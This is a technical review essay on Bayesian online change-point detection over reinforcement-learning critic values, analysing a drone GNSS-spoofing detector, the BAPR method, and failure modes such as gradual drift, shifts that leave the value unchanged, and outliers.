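On normal flights, the Q-values rose towards zero as the drone neared its goal. On disturbed flights, they fell after the disturbance began and stayed low, and the drone failed its mission and made an emergency landing. Normal progress cannot explain the drop, because it raises the values.

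Panda and Guo interpret the lower values as a loss of the agent's trust in its own evaluations, but the critic only estimates the return for a drone at the reported position. In the companion study, the goal is at (10, 10, 5.5) and flights start near (0, 2, 5), about 12.8 units away. The false position, (0, 0, 0), is 15.2 units from the goal. If the detector study used the same goal and similar starts, the false position made the drone appear farther from the goal than at take-off, so a low value would be correct for that position.

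This matters for the choice of detector, because a check on the measured distance to the goal would detect the same change without a critic. Once the slide ends, the measured position also stops moving however the drone flies, and an even simpler check would detect that. The study includes neither check. It also does not test a false position about as far from the goal as the true one, which might hardly change the Q-values.

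### The detector line by line

The printed algorithm has the following steps:

1. Before the mission, calculate the mean and variance of the Q-values from nominal flights.
2. At each time step, estimate the position, form the state, choose the action and ask the critic for the value q_t.
3. For each run length l, calculate the density of q_t under a normal distribution.
4. Multiply these densities by the previous run-length probabilities, apply the growth and change steps with a constant hazard H, and normalise.
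5. Store the result in a matrix with one entry for each time and run length.
6. Update the mean of each run to include q_t.
7. Find the most probable run length and raise an alarm if it is at most τ.

In the first step, the paper mistakenly defines σ₀, its symbol for the standard deviation, as the variance of the nominal values. The program may contain the same error. If it passed the variance to a function that expects a standard deviation, a true spread of 10 would become an assumed spread of 100, and the detector would miss almost every change. If the true spread were below 1, the detector would be too sensitive. The good reported results suggest that the program avoided the mistake or that the values were on a scale where it did little harm.

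For the third step, the paper invokes a normal-inverse-gamma prior, which leads to a Student-t predictive distribution. The formula in the paper is instead a normal density,

$$q_t \mid l \;\sim\; N\!\left(\mu_{l,t-1},\; \sigma^2 + \sigma_{l,t-1}^2\right),$$

with σ² fixed in advance. This is the known-variance model. The second variance is the uncertainty about the run's mean, but the paper gives no formula for updating it.

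A known variance is a reasonable simplification if the estimate is good, but the normal climb in value inflates this one, as explained earlier.

The sixth step uses the formula

$$\mu_{l,t} = \frac{l\,\mu_{l-1,t-1} + q_t}{l+1}.$$

For l = 0 this gives μ = q_t, so a new run starts from the newest value, whereas in Adams and MacKay's algorithm it starts from the prior. This change lets a new run move to the new level at once without the designer having to choose a wide prior. But it adds one step of delay, because the first value after a jump is scored only under the old runs. The nominal mean has almost no effect in this version, since it counts as a single observation in the first run.

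The paper also calls the nominal mean and variance a prior, which may mean that the program restarts every run from them. In that case, the prior for a new segment would be too narrow, and a large drop would be only weak evidence of a change. The two readings describe different detectors, and the paper does not specify which one produced the results.

### Results against three other methods

Panda and Guo compared BOCPD with three alternatives over 20 test episodes. The first was an autoencoder built from long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a recurrent network that learns to reproduce normal sequences and flags those it reproduces badly. The second was the Page-Hinkley test, a sequential test for a change in the mean. The third set thresholds on properties of the satellite signal. Panda and Guo present the results in a bar chart and describe them in words, but do not include a table of numbers.

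| Method | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOCPD on Q-values | Near-perfect | Low | Low |
| LSTM autoencoder | Lower than BOCPD | Higher than BOCPD | Elevated |
| Page-Hinkley test | Much lower | Frequent | Higher than BOCPD |
| Signal thresholds | Much lower | Frequent | Higher than BOCPD |

The paper attributes the low accuracy of the Page-Hinkley test and the signal thresholds to late or inconsistent detection, and the autoencoder's false positives to sensitivity to harmless changes in the environment. It doesn't report the detection delay in steps for any method. This is a serious omission when the position drifts gradually, because an alarm after 5 steps would come when the position estimate had moved 10 per cent of the way to the false point, and an alarm after 25 steps would come when it had moved halfway.

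The comparison with signal thresholds favored BOCPD because the simulated false signals imitate real ones closely enough to pass the usual signal checks. The result shows that the critic's values contain information those checks miss, but not how BOCPD compares with a detector that could also catch these false signals.

The other two comparisons are harder to interpret because the paper does not say which data the Page-Hinkley test and the autoencoder monitored. If both monitored the Q-values, the advantage came from BOCPD. If they monitored positions, it may have come from using the critic's values, and a simple test on Q-values might have done as well. The paper also does not explain how their thresholds were set, so BOCPD may have been better tuned.

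The error bars show the standard deviation across episodes, but 20 episodes are too few to support a claim of near-perfect reliability. Even if BOCPD detected the attack in all 20, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability of missing one would be 14 per cent. If none of the 20 flights had a false alarm before the attack, the same limit would apply to the probability of a false alarm. The paper does not report whether any test flights had no attack.

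Accuracy is also a weak summary if most steps belong to one class. If an attack starts at step 100 of a 500-step flight and continues to the end, a monitor that raises an alarm at every step is 80 per cent accurate.

### Whether the printed alarm rule can work

The rule in the seventh step can miss a change entirely, which matters most for gradual changes. A new run becomes more probable than the old one only after it has collected enough values, and the most probable run length then falls to that number of values, not to zero. If that number is greater than τ, the monitor doesn't raise an alarm for the change then or later, because the new run only gets longer. For a jump of one standard deviation and H = 0.01, the rough formula for the delay gives 9 steps, so a monitor with τ = 5 would miss the jump.

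Suppose that a flight takes 200 one-second steps at constant speed, the critic is exact and the drone never comes near the obstacle. Under the study's reward, the value is −56 at take-off, −17 at step 100 and 3 just before arrival. The standard deviation of all 200 values is 18. With the companion study's layout, the critic would assign the false position a value of −73. The slide therefore lowers the value from −17 to −73 over 50 steps, a drop of 3.1 standard deviations.

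Suppose, for simplicity, that the value had been steady at −17 for a long time before the slide and then fell by the same amount at each step. With H = 0.01, a new run would become more probable than the old one about 20 steps into the slide, when the new run contained about 14 values. A monitor with τ = 10 would miss this switch, and one with τ = 15 would raise an alarm lasting only a few steps. On the flight described above, the old run would average about −26 because of the earlier climb. The value would have to fall by 9 before it dropped below that average, so the switch would probably come later.

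The climb alone can also cause a switch of runs before the slide begins, dropping the most probable run length to between 30 and 40. The threshold τ must therefore be large enough to catch the slide but small enough to ignore the climb. The paper does not give its τ, so readers cannot tell whether it was in a suitable range for the trained critic, or whether the researchers chose it after seeing the test flights.

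Even with a suitable τ, the rule as printed does not fit the reported accuracy. It gives false alarms for the first τ steps of every flight unless the program ignores them. With τ = 15, that is a false-positive rate of at least 15 per cent over the 100 steps before the attack, if the study scored each step separately. The paper does not mention a warm-up or excluding the start of a mission.

After the slide, the position estimate stops moving, the Q-value settles at a low level and the new run becomes longer than τ. The alarm then stops although the position is still false, so every later step counts as a miss. An emergency landing soon after the slide would limit the number of misses, but the paper does not give the landing times.

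Near-perfect accuracy therefore suggests that the program ignored alarms at take-off and kept an alarm on once it had started, or that the study scored whole flights by some other rule. The error bars make scoring by step more likely, since each episode seems to have its own accuracy. The results may still be correct, but a program written from the printed algorithm would probably not reproduce them.

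### What one simulated disturbance can show

The study shows that a false input can cause a large and lasting change in the value estimates of a critic trained only on normal flights. It also shows that some version of BOCPD can detect this change in a simulator without training on examples of attacks.

The results do not establish how large the benefit would be in practice. Every attack began at the same time, moved the position estimate to the same point and took the same number of steps, so the results do not cover a fault at take-off, a smaller displacement or a change in the drone's dynamics, such as a damaged rotor. Real flights also have wind and sensor faults, which could change the value during normal operation and cause false alarms that the simulator cannot produce.

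In the companion study, Panda and colleagues tested two kinds of false position that their agents had not met in training. A constant error often kept the ordinary agents from reaching the goal within 500 steps. When the error varied with the position of nearby obstacles, they usually reached it, but by less efficient routes. In the second case, the critic's values should still climb towards the end of the flight, so the lasting drop that BOCPD detected in the 2025 study might never appear.

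### Later work

The detector study appears to have no revised version or independent replication as of December 2026. The revised companion study, which cites work from 2026, still cites it as a preprint. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) call the detector study the "closest adjacency" to their method for estimating when an attack on a group of drones began, but they did not rerun it or compare their results with it.

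Panda and Guo planned to connect the detector to a policy that could adapt and switch to other sensors, but their later work has taken different approaches. The companion study trains an agent to tolerate false positions instead of detecting them. Under a constant position error, the adapted agent completed 99 to 100 per cent of its missions, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for the best of the other robust agents. The training keeps the distribution of the critic's temporal-difference errors similar as the disturbances grow stronger. A monitor on those errors would have less to detect, so a designer who wants both a tolerant policy and a sensitive monitor may need a separate critic for the monitor.

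*Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026) addresses unreliable satellite positions in cities and estimates trust without a critic. Its position filter uses the drone's motion sensors to predict where the drone should be, then compares the prediction with the satellite measurement. The discrepancy updates a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight the filter gives to the satellites. In simulations of ten missions, this reduced errors in the estimated position by 80 per cent. The number is meant to measure the reliability of the position itself, so unlike a Q-value, it does not depend on how far the drone is from its goal.

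In the closest follow-up, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) monitored a different critic signal, the temporal-difference error. Panda recorded it for a DDPG agent with a frozen critic, on normal flights and under two subtle kinds of false position. On normal flights, the average error over an episode stayed close to zero. Under attack, the averages spread out and moved below zero, meaning that the rewards and next values were lower than the critic had predicted. However, the errors at individual steps overlapped heavily with normal ones.

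This pattern favours detectors that combine evidence over many steps. If an attack shifts each error by a tenth of its standard deviation, the shift is barely detectable in a single error, but the average of 100 independent errors shifts by one full standard deviation of that average. An online monitor has to build up this evidence during the flight, whereas Panda averaged over complete episodes. The study did not run BOCPD or any other detector on the errors, and it does not cite the 2025 preprint. The reward also depends on the drone's true distance from obstacles, which may not be available on board, so Panda presents the result as a sign of potential rather than a ready-to-use detector.

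## Bayesian detectors on rewards and critic disagreement

Panda and Guo's drone monitor tracks Q-values. The closest other studies run Bayesian detectors on rewards or on a mixture of rewards and disagreement among critics. After detecting a change, their agents discount old data or become more cautious, whereas the drone monitor hands control to a backup.

### Rewards as the monitored stream

*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) applies the run-length calculation to a bandit problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and these probabilities change abruptly at unknown times. The detector uses only the reward from the arm just chosen, with no state or critic involved.

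Each run stores a count of ones and zeros for every arm. Before each choice, the agent draws a run length at random from the posterior, draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the data in that run, and picks the arm with the highest payoff. If the run that began 20 steps ago has probability 0.3, the agent ignores all older data in 30 per cent of its choices. This method needs no alarm threshold, and Mellor and Shapiro note that it avoids the difficulty of handling false alarms. A drone monitor still needs a threshold, however, because a backup controller is either on or off.

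In simulations of a million steps, with all arms changing together about every 10,000 steps, the agent chose an inferior arm 5,900 times on average. Another method, which gives older rewards less weight, did so 15,500 times, and a standard method that assumes no changes did so 178,300 times. But on six artificial environments from a 2006 competition, where most payoffs followed periodic patterns, the agent made 67,200 mistakes in total, compared with 34,700 for a version of the winning method. A variant of the agent that updated its estimates only for the chosen arm made 35,800, so the assumption of abrupt changes does not explain the whole gap.

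In the workshop paper *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024) moved from bandits to control tasks. Their robust Bayesian detector tracks the agent's performance, measured by either expected reward or a new quantity, the hindsight approximate reward (HAR). Like a frozen critic's value estimate, HAR uses only states and actions, so a detector tracking it can run when rewards are late or missing but cannot detect a change in the reward alone.

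According to the abstract, the detector found a range of changes "more effectively" than baseline tests, with either measure of performance. Shmakov and colleagues omit "more effectively" from the version on the workshop's website. The abstract gives no formula for HAR, does not name the tasks or the baseline tests, and reports no detection delay or false alarm rate. It supports the idea of monitoring a substitute for reward but gives no figures that a designer could use to calibrate a detector.

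A detector can also monitor state transitions instead of performance, as *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* does. This can reveal a change in the dynamics directly, but not whether the change matters to the task.

### The surprise signal in BAPR

In *BAPR*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) combined a run-length detector with an ensemble of critics. The first version, from May 2026, studies simulated robots whose physics switches between regimes at unknown times. A switch multiplies gravity, body mass or joint damping by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The agent keeps training through the switches. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions, with ten critics.

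The detector observes one number, called surprise, which combines three quantities. The first is a reward z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the reward is from its usual level. The second is the spread of the ten critics' value estimates relative to its usual size. The third is a regularisation term based on the size of the critics' weights.

Only the spread would be of much use on a drone with frozen critics. The z-score needs rewards during the flight, and the regularisation term would be constant because a frozen critic's weights never change. The signal does not include the average of the value estimates. BAPR tests critic disagreement, the last candidate signal considered earlier, only in combination with rewards, so it does not test whether value estimates alone would reveal the switches.

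The detector also runs on a different timescale from an in-flight monitor. It updates once per training iteration, which is a batch of simulated experience followed by network updates. In one set of experiments, Zhang and Zheng equate 1,000 iterations with about 250,000 environment steps, or 250 per iteration. At that rate, a 500-step flight would give the detector two values.

### Why a surprise lengthens the run

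In standard BOCPD, a jump favours short runs because each run estimates the signal's level from its own data. BAPR's runs store no such estimate. The likelihood of a surprise depends only on the run length h, through the variance

$$\sigma^2(h) = 0.1 + 0.05\,h$$

The program tracks run lengths from 0 to 19, so the variance ranges from 0.1 to 1.05. If the density is normal with mean zero, a surprise of 0 has density 1.26 under run length 0 and 0.39 under run length 19, so calm periods favour short runs. A surprise of 2 has density 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ under run length 0 and 0.058 under run length 19, so it nearly rules out the shortest runs. The expected run length therefore rises after a change.

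With BAPR's default hazard of 0.05, the expected run length settles near 5 if the surprise stays at 0, however long the regime has lasted. One surprise of 2 then raises it to about 10. The expected run length is therefore a smoothed measure of recent surprise, not an estimate of the time since the last change. For this reason, the limit of 20 run lengths does less harm than it would in standard BOCPD, even though regimes last 60 iterations on average.

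The program divides the expected run length by 19 and compares the result with its own moving average. The excess, λ_w, is the strength of the alarm, which is about 0.25 in the example. Zhang and Zheng chose this rule because, in their experiments, it was less sensitive to errors in the surprise model than a fixed threshold was.

They also derive a bound on the detection delay, which comes to about two iterations in a typical case. The proof assumes that values observed after a switch favour shorter run lengths. Under the likelihood in their program, these values favour longer run lengths, so the bound does not apply to the detector they ran.

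### More caution after an alarm

An alarm changes how BAPR trains its policy. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, training favours actions with a high value of

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_{\text{ens}}(s,a), \qquad \beta = -2 - 0.5\,\lambda_w$$

Here Q̄ is the average of the critics' estimates and σ_ens is their standard deviation. In calm periods β is −2, which deducts two standard deviations from an action's score. An alarm increases the deduction, which steers the policy towards actions the critics agree on.

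The increase is small. Zhang and Zheng report that λ_w stays at or below 0.4, so β varies only between −2 and −2.2. Suppose one action has an average estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 0.52. In calm periods their scores are 8.00 and 7.96, so the first action scores higher. At the strongest alarm the scores are 7.80 and 7.86, so the policy should learn to prefer the second, but only because the two were nearly tied in calm periods.

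Zhang and Zheng see safety as the main attraction. They argue that a false alarm can make the agent temporarily too cautious but never too optimistic. A computer-checked proof confirms that an alarm never raises β above −2, which follows directly from subtracting a non-negative number. The proof does not show that the action with less disagreement is safer. If a drone loses part of a rotor, all ten critics may agree about a familiar sharp turn because they learned its value before the damage, and more caution would then favour the turn.

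Unnecessary caution can also reduce performance. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, BAPR scored below the baseline it extends. Zhang and Zheng suspect that ordinary stumbles raised the surprise and caused false alarms, since a stumble lowers the reward and takes the robot into unfamiliar states, much as a change in physics would. However, in related experiments with switching physics, none of the methods learned to walk well, so Walker2d is a poor test of the detector.

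Other responses act on the training data. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* discards stored experience from before the shift but keeps the model's learned representation. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* treats an alarm as a sign that past experience should be used cautiously, and leaves adaptation to a later step. Caution is better than discarding data if the alarm is false, because the old experience remains available.

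None of these responses would help a drone with a frozen policy during a flight. In BAPR, β affects the actions only through further training. To use the same idea in flight, a designer could train a policy that takes the level of caution as an input, or score several candidate actions with the critics at each step.

An alarm that depends on the critics and also affects their training can create a feedback loop. Zhang and Zheng illustrate this with one state, one action and two regimes whose rewards differ by Δ. The program's belief in the better regime is k times the current value estimate, so a higher estimate raises the next training target. Each update multiplies the difference between two estimates by γ + kΔ, instead of by γ as in ordinary training. With γ = 0.99, the difference stops shrinking once kΔ reaches 0.01. The solution is to calculate the belief first and hold it fixed during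 the update.

### Detected switches and returns

The only direct count of detections comes from one training run on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The detector found 13 of the run's 22 regime switches, with a median delay of 13 iterations, or about 3,250 environment steps at 250 steps per iteration. Elsewhere, Zhang and Zheng say the alarm level spikes within two or three iterations, which is much faster than this median.

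A switch counted as detected if the entropy of the belief, a measure of how widely its probability is spread, rose within 50 iterations. The count of detections is hard to interpret because Zhang and Zheng do not report how often the entropy rose without a switch. Rises occurring at random, once every 56 iterations on average, would also detect 59 per cent of switches, the same share as the detector's 13 of 22. Their median delay would be about 20 iterations, so the detector was somewhat faster than chance, but 13 detections in one run are weak evidence. If regime lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60, as the switching schedule implies, more than half of the regimes are shorter than the 50-iteration window, so some of the rises may have been caused by the next switch.

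A separate experiment on HalfCheetah, the running task, tested BAPR with parts removed. The table gives the average return over the last 200 iterations, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Version | Training runs | Mean return | Difference from full BAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPR | 5 | 17,862 ± 3,327 | |
| Detector runs but does not change caution | 3 | 16,301 ± 3,267 | −9% |
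| No detector | 3 | 14,152 ± 3,661 | −21% |
| Caution rises after a drop in reward | 3 | 12,279 ± 3,120 | −31% |
| No learned representation of the regime | 3 | 9,392 ± 1,073 | −47% |

Removing the detector lowered the mean return by 3,710. There were few runs and their returns varied widely, so an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss runs from −3,500 to 10,900, and the data are compatible with no benefit. One of the five runs of the full agent returned 13,782, less than the mean without the detector.

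The 21 per cent loss also does not measure the value of caution, because β stays at −2 both in the version without a detector and in the version whose detector does not affect caution. The gap between them must come from chance or from another use of the detector, since BAPR also gives its belief to the critics as an input. The 9 per cent difference is the better estimate of the benefit of caution, but it is smaller than its standard error. The version that became cautious after a drop in reward did worse on average than the one with no detector, although that difference is also within the noise.

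The learned representation of the regime made the largest difference. It was trained on regime labels from the simulator, which a designer would not have for an unforeseen fault. Zhang and Zheng also attribute BAPR's best result, on Ant, to the regime information the critics receive. BAPR's average return on Ant was about four and a half times that of ESCP, a method that infers the regime from recent observations without a change detector. But it was only 20 per cent above plain SAC, so much of the gap with ESCP is due to ESCP's poor performance. On HalfCheetah, BAPR and ESCP were within 3 per cent of each other.

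An early design saved the detector's belief with each piece of experience, and the critics later trained on that saved belief. In five HalfCheetah runs, the average return was 15,894 with saved beliefs and 17,862 when the program used its current belief for all experience. Zhang and Zheng think the early beliefs were mostly noise and continued to distort the critics' estimates for the rest of training.

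### The revised version

The revised paper keeps the name BAPR but drops run-length detection. It covers a narrower problem, in which the signs of some actuator commands reverse, so that a command to bend a joint straightens it. The robot has four possible sign patterns, all given to the program in advance, and a filter keeps a probability for each.

At each step, a learned model estimates from the robot's movement which command the actuators carried out. The filter compares this estimate with what each pattern would have produced from the command the program sent, and shifts probability towards the patterns that fit. The program then reverses the signs of the next command where necessary. The policy is frozen and always acts as if the robot were in its normal regime. The filter uses neither rewards nor critics.

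Zhang and Zheng justify the new design by pointing out that the regimes differ only in how commands translate into movement. One policy can therefore serve all of them once the program knows the pattern, without switching between separately trained policies. In a preliminary test on HalfCheetah, correcting the commands gave an average return of 4,076, compared with 3,246 for switching among several policies and 1,425 for a single robust policy. They add that arbitrary changes in dynamics would need "a different mechanism, not another threshold adjustment".

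The main test used ten newly trained policies on HalfCheetah and 450 regime switches. The filter identified the correct regime at 98.55 per cent of steps, but this figure is high partly because each 1,000-step episode had only three switches. Over the first eight steps after a switch, the filter was wrong 46.8 per cent of the time, or for about 3.7 steps. The median delay until its first correct estimate was three steps, though later estimates could still be wrong.

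The corrected policy earned an average return of 3,297, compared with 2,287 for SAC with the same amount of policy training and 3,422 for the corrected policy with perfect knowledge of the regime. The method still failed Zhang and Zheng's preregistered success criterion, partly because it beat SAC with seven of the ten policies and the criterion required eight.

More accurate detection did not always improve control. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the filter was right at 81 per cent of steps, compared with 51 per cent for estimates from single movements. The average returns were −6.76 with the filter and −6.47 with the single-movement estimates, a difference within the margin of error. Some wrong estimates evidently had little effect on returns, so a detector's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much it helps the controller.

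The two versions' detection results are not a direct comparison of run-length detection with a regime filter, because almost everything else also changed.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Detector observes | Rewards, critic disagreement and critic weights | Commands and resulting movements |
| What changes | Gravity, mass or damping | Signs of actuator commands |
| Possible regimes | Unknown to the detector | Four, all known |
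| Policy | Still training | Frozen |
| Detector updates | Once per training iteration | Once per control step |
| Counts as success | Entropy rises within 50 iterations | Estimated regime is correct |
| Result | 13 of 22 switches, median delay 13 iterations | 98.55% of steps correct, median delay 3 steps |

The 13 of 22 is a share of switches, while 98.55 per cent is a share of all steps, most of which come long after a switch. The delays are also measured in different units, and 13 iterations are thousands of environment steps. The revised task is also easier to diagnose, because a reversed actuator can show up in a single movement, whereas a slightly heavier body may take many steps to recognise.

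The regime filter could not replace a change-point detector on a drone that may develop an unforeseen fault. Its probabilities always add up to 1 over the four known patterns, so it would assign a damaged rotor to the closest of them, even if none fitted well.

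## Shifts that are missed and alarms that are false

A plot of the most probable run length against time helps diagnose missed shifts and false alarms. While nothing changes, the line climbs by one at each step. After an abrupt change, it falls almost to zero and starts to climb again. Most monitoring failures produce a different pattern, but a harmless change can look exactly like a fault.

### Gradual drift

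Adams and MacKay define change points as "abrupt variations" in the parameters that generate the data. BOCPD detects a gradual fault much later than a sudden one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the hazard is 0.01, a new run needs about 4.6 nats of evidence to overtake the old one. After a jump of 3 standard deviations, each value adds 3²/2 = 4.5 nats on average, so two values are enough.

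If the mean instead rises to 3 over 50 steps, it is only 0.06k after k steps. The average evidence after n steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{(0.06\,k)^2}{2} \approx 0.0006\,n^3$$

This reaches 4.6 after about 20 steps, when the mean has risen to 1.2. Even the 20-step figure is for a detector that knows the exact path of the drift and when it began.

BOCPD is given neither, and each of its runs has a constant mean, so a new run can only approximate the ramp by a level. With a prior variance of 9 for the new run, and an old run so long that its mean stays at 0, the new run takes about 24 steps to overtake the old one. If the old run contains only 20 values when the drift begins, the new run takes about 29 steps, because the old run's mean rises with the data, reaching 0.5 by step 29, which makes the drifting values look less unusual.

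Slower ramps take longer to detect. With a known path, a rise to 3 takes 50 steps to detect when it is spread over 200 steps, and 92 when it is spread over 500. Some drifts never cause a switch of runs. If the mean rises by only 0.5 over a 500-step flight, the averages of the two halves differ by 0.25, and splitting the flight in the middle gains 3.9 nats, less than the 4.6 required.

During a drift, the line in the run-length plot falls only part of the way to zero. In the 50-step example it falls to about 16, and it may fall again later when the run that covers the lower part of the ramp no longer fits the data. Many neighbouring starting times are about equally plausible, so the full distribution looks like a smear instead of a sharp line. An unknown noise variance can blur it further, as in Yoshizawa's stream of rising steps, where the dark band of probable run lengths gradually fades.

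One remedy is to give the first run so many nominal values that data from the flight barely change its mean. The rise of 0.5 then causes a switch after nearly 400 steps. But a flight whose normal level is slightly different also looks like a drift, so this remedy works only for drifts that are large compared with the normal variation between flights.

Another approach is to forecast the normal trend and test the forecast errors. Glock, Sobieczky and colleagues (2023) did this for bearings, which wear quickly at first, then steadily, and then increasingly fast as they fail. They trained a model on earlier records to forecast the next stretch of data and ran CUSUM on the errors. When few false alarms were allowed, this detected changes sooner than several other online methods, including a Bayesian one. The method needs training data that contain the normal trends. It also forecasts from recent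 values, so a slow enough fault can shift the forecasts along with the data.

### Shifts that leave the value unchanged

In the simple reward scheme, an exact critic's value depends only on the number of steps to the goal. A drone 50 steps north of the goal and a drone 50 steps east of it both have a value of 0.61. Suppose a constant error shifts the drone's measured position from one of these places to the other. The drone steers for the goal from its measured position, so the measured distance shrinks and the value climbs from 0.61 towards 1, just as on a normal flight. But the drone misses the goal by a distance equal to the error.

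The inputs may also fail to show the change. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a critic must give the same value to two situations that look the same in its inputs, even if their future returns differ. The drone's state does not include the condition of its rotors, so the value stays the same when a rotor cracks and changes only if the drone's movement does.

In both cases the run-length plot shows an unbroken diagonal. Changing the hazard rate or threshold does not help, because the signal contains no evidence of the fault. An attacker who knows about the monitor may also be able to avoid detection.

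### Ordinary and inflated values on unfamiliar states

When a state is unlike anything in the training data, the critic extrapolates. Suppose the drone flew towards the goal at 4 to 6 metres per second in training, and the critic learned that each extra metre per second adds 0.05 to the value. At a certain distance from the goal, the value at 6 metres per second is 0.61. If a faulty sensor reports 10 metres per second and the critic extrapolates linearly, the value rises to 0.81, which looks like good progress. If the sensor reports 15, the value rises to 1.06, which is more than the highest possible return. Checking whether the value is within the range of possible returns would catch the error at 15 metres per second but not at 10.

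*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, explains how critics trained on a fixed dataset can learn inflated values. The training target it describes uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. If the dataset never contains that action, no recorded outcome corrects an overestimate, and later updates spread the error to other states.

A shift is harder to detect when the critic assigns ordinary values to unfamiliar states. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a critic in a simulated roundabout on new combinations of objects that had appeared separately in training. The critic gave these scenes about the same values as familiar ones. The comparison included both failed and successful drives, so a monitor on these values would have had little to detect.

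Other critics give values that are too low. Deng and colleagues used a critic to predict how often a robot policy would complete chains of five manipulation tasks. The critic's estimated success rate was close for the first task (0.95, against a true rate of 0.96) but too low for all five in a row (0.54, against 0.76). The researchers attribute the growing error to a scarcity of data on the situations in which later tasks begin. A drone monitor might similarly raise a false alarm in a rare state that the policy handles well.

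How the critic was trained also matters. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) regularises a critic selectively, according to how unfamiliar an action is, and its critic gave harmful unfamiliar actions persistently low values. *Shape Your Body* (2026) used a frozen critic to search for better robot bodies. Predicted values stayed close to actual returns even when the design change was two to five times the one the search had found, depending on the robot, and both declined smoothly with distance from a reference design. The critic overestimated returns mainly where the search had exploited its errors. Random faults are not selected to exploit such errors, so inflated values may be less common in monitoring than in training.

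These results come from different tasks and training methods, and none of the studies ran a change-point detector. A designer cannot assume that the value estimate will drop when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, and should test the critic on simulated faults before relying on it.

### Signals that can fill the gap

One option is to monitor disagreement between critics, a signal considered earlier. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) changed actions by six increasing amounts in a puzzle task and compared two critics' predictions with simulated returns. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.943, which with only six levels means the two rankings matched except for one pair of neighbours. This supports a trend on average but doesn't show that disagreement is a reliable warning for each state. Disagreement also cannot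 reveal an error that both critics share (*CARE-VI*, 2026).

A model of the drone's movement can detect faults that leave the value unchanged. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses a model that learns which next states normally follow a state and action, and reports detection up to 17 per cent better than earlier methods. The model can be fairly simple. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the likelihood of a movement with that of its reverse, and found no advantage over a model of forward movement alone, which detected faults sooner. This approach requires a second learned model with its own nominal data and threshold. That model may still miss a constant position error, because the measured movements remain normal.

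### Outliers under normal and Student-t predictions

A single corrupted position reading can produce an extreme value estimate. In the earlier example, the old run has 20 values that average 0, and a new run's mean has a prior variance of 9. BOCPD compares the two runs' densities at the new value. A normal density falls so fast in its tails that the ratio of the new run's density to the old run's becomes very large at an extreme value. With a hazard of 0.01, the new run becomes more probable than the old one when this ratio exceeds 99.

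When the noise variance is unknown, BOCPD uses a Student-t predictive distribution, whose heavier tails reduce the ratio but do not remove the problem. Knoblauch and colleagues explain that heavier tails raise the density under both the new run and the old one, and only the ratio matters. The table gives the ratio for three sizes of outlier, using the same Student-t settings as before. The last column uses a robust score with a setting β, described below.

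| New value | Normal | Student-t | Normal with robust score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 110 | 13 |
| 6 | 1.5 million | 11,000 | 30 |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 38 million | 11 |

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt et al., 2026) shows why the Student-t ratio keeps growing. A run with more data has more degrees of freedom and so lighter tails, which means a sufficiently extreme value always favours the newer run. Here the old run has 30 degrees of freedom and the new one has 10, so for very large outliers, doubling the value multiplies the ratio by about 2²⁰, or roughly a million.

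After a moderate outlier, the line in the run-length plot drops to 1 and returns to the old diagonal within a step or two. After a more extreme outlier, the line may stay below the old diagonal, and then only the new run's mean distinguishes the outlier from a lasting change.

### Robust scores and their delay

Knoblauch and colleagues replace each run's predictive density f, evaluated at the new value x, with the score

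$$\exp\left(\frac{f(x)^{\beta}}{\beta} - \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz\right)$$

The integral does not depend on x. As x becomes more extreme, f(x) and the first term approach zero, so the score levels off at a positive number, whereas an ordinary density would keep falling. As β approaches zero, the method becomes standard BOCPD. In the example with β = 0.15, the ratio peaks at about 30 and then declines, so no single value can make the new run more probable than the old one. Knoblauch and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for linear regression models, provided that β and the hazard are suitable and the predictive variance is not too small.

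A lasting jump to 4 takes slightly longer to detect under this score. The run that began with the jump has a probability of 0.12 after one value and 0.79 after two, compared with 0.74 and 0.99 under standard BOCPD. The added delay is longer for small shifts. If both levels are known, a jump of one standard deviation adds 0.34 nats of evidence per value instead of 0.5, so the delay rises from about 9 steps to 13 or 14.

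Knoblauch and colleagues tested the method on the well-log record, keeping the outliers that Adams and MacKay had removed for their demonstration. Under standard BOCPD, the most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, and more than 90 per cent of these declared changes were false. (In this study, a run of length 0 already includes the newest value, so its probability can rise.) The robust version's most probable run length never fell to zero in response to an outlier. The full method also makes each run's parameter estimates robust, which requires numerical approximation. It took up to half a second per value on a laptop-class processor, too slow for a drone that acts ten times a second.

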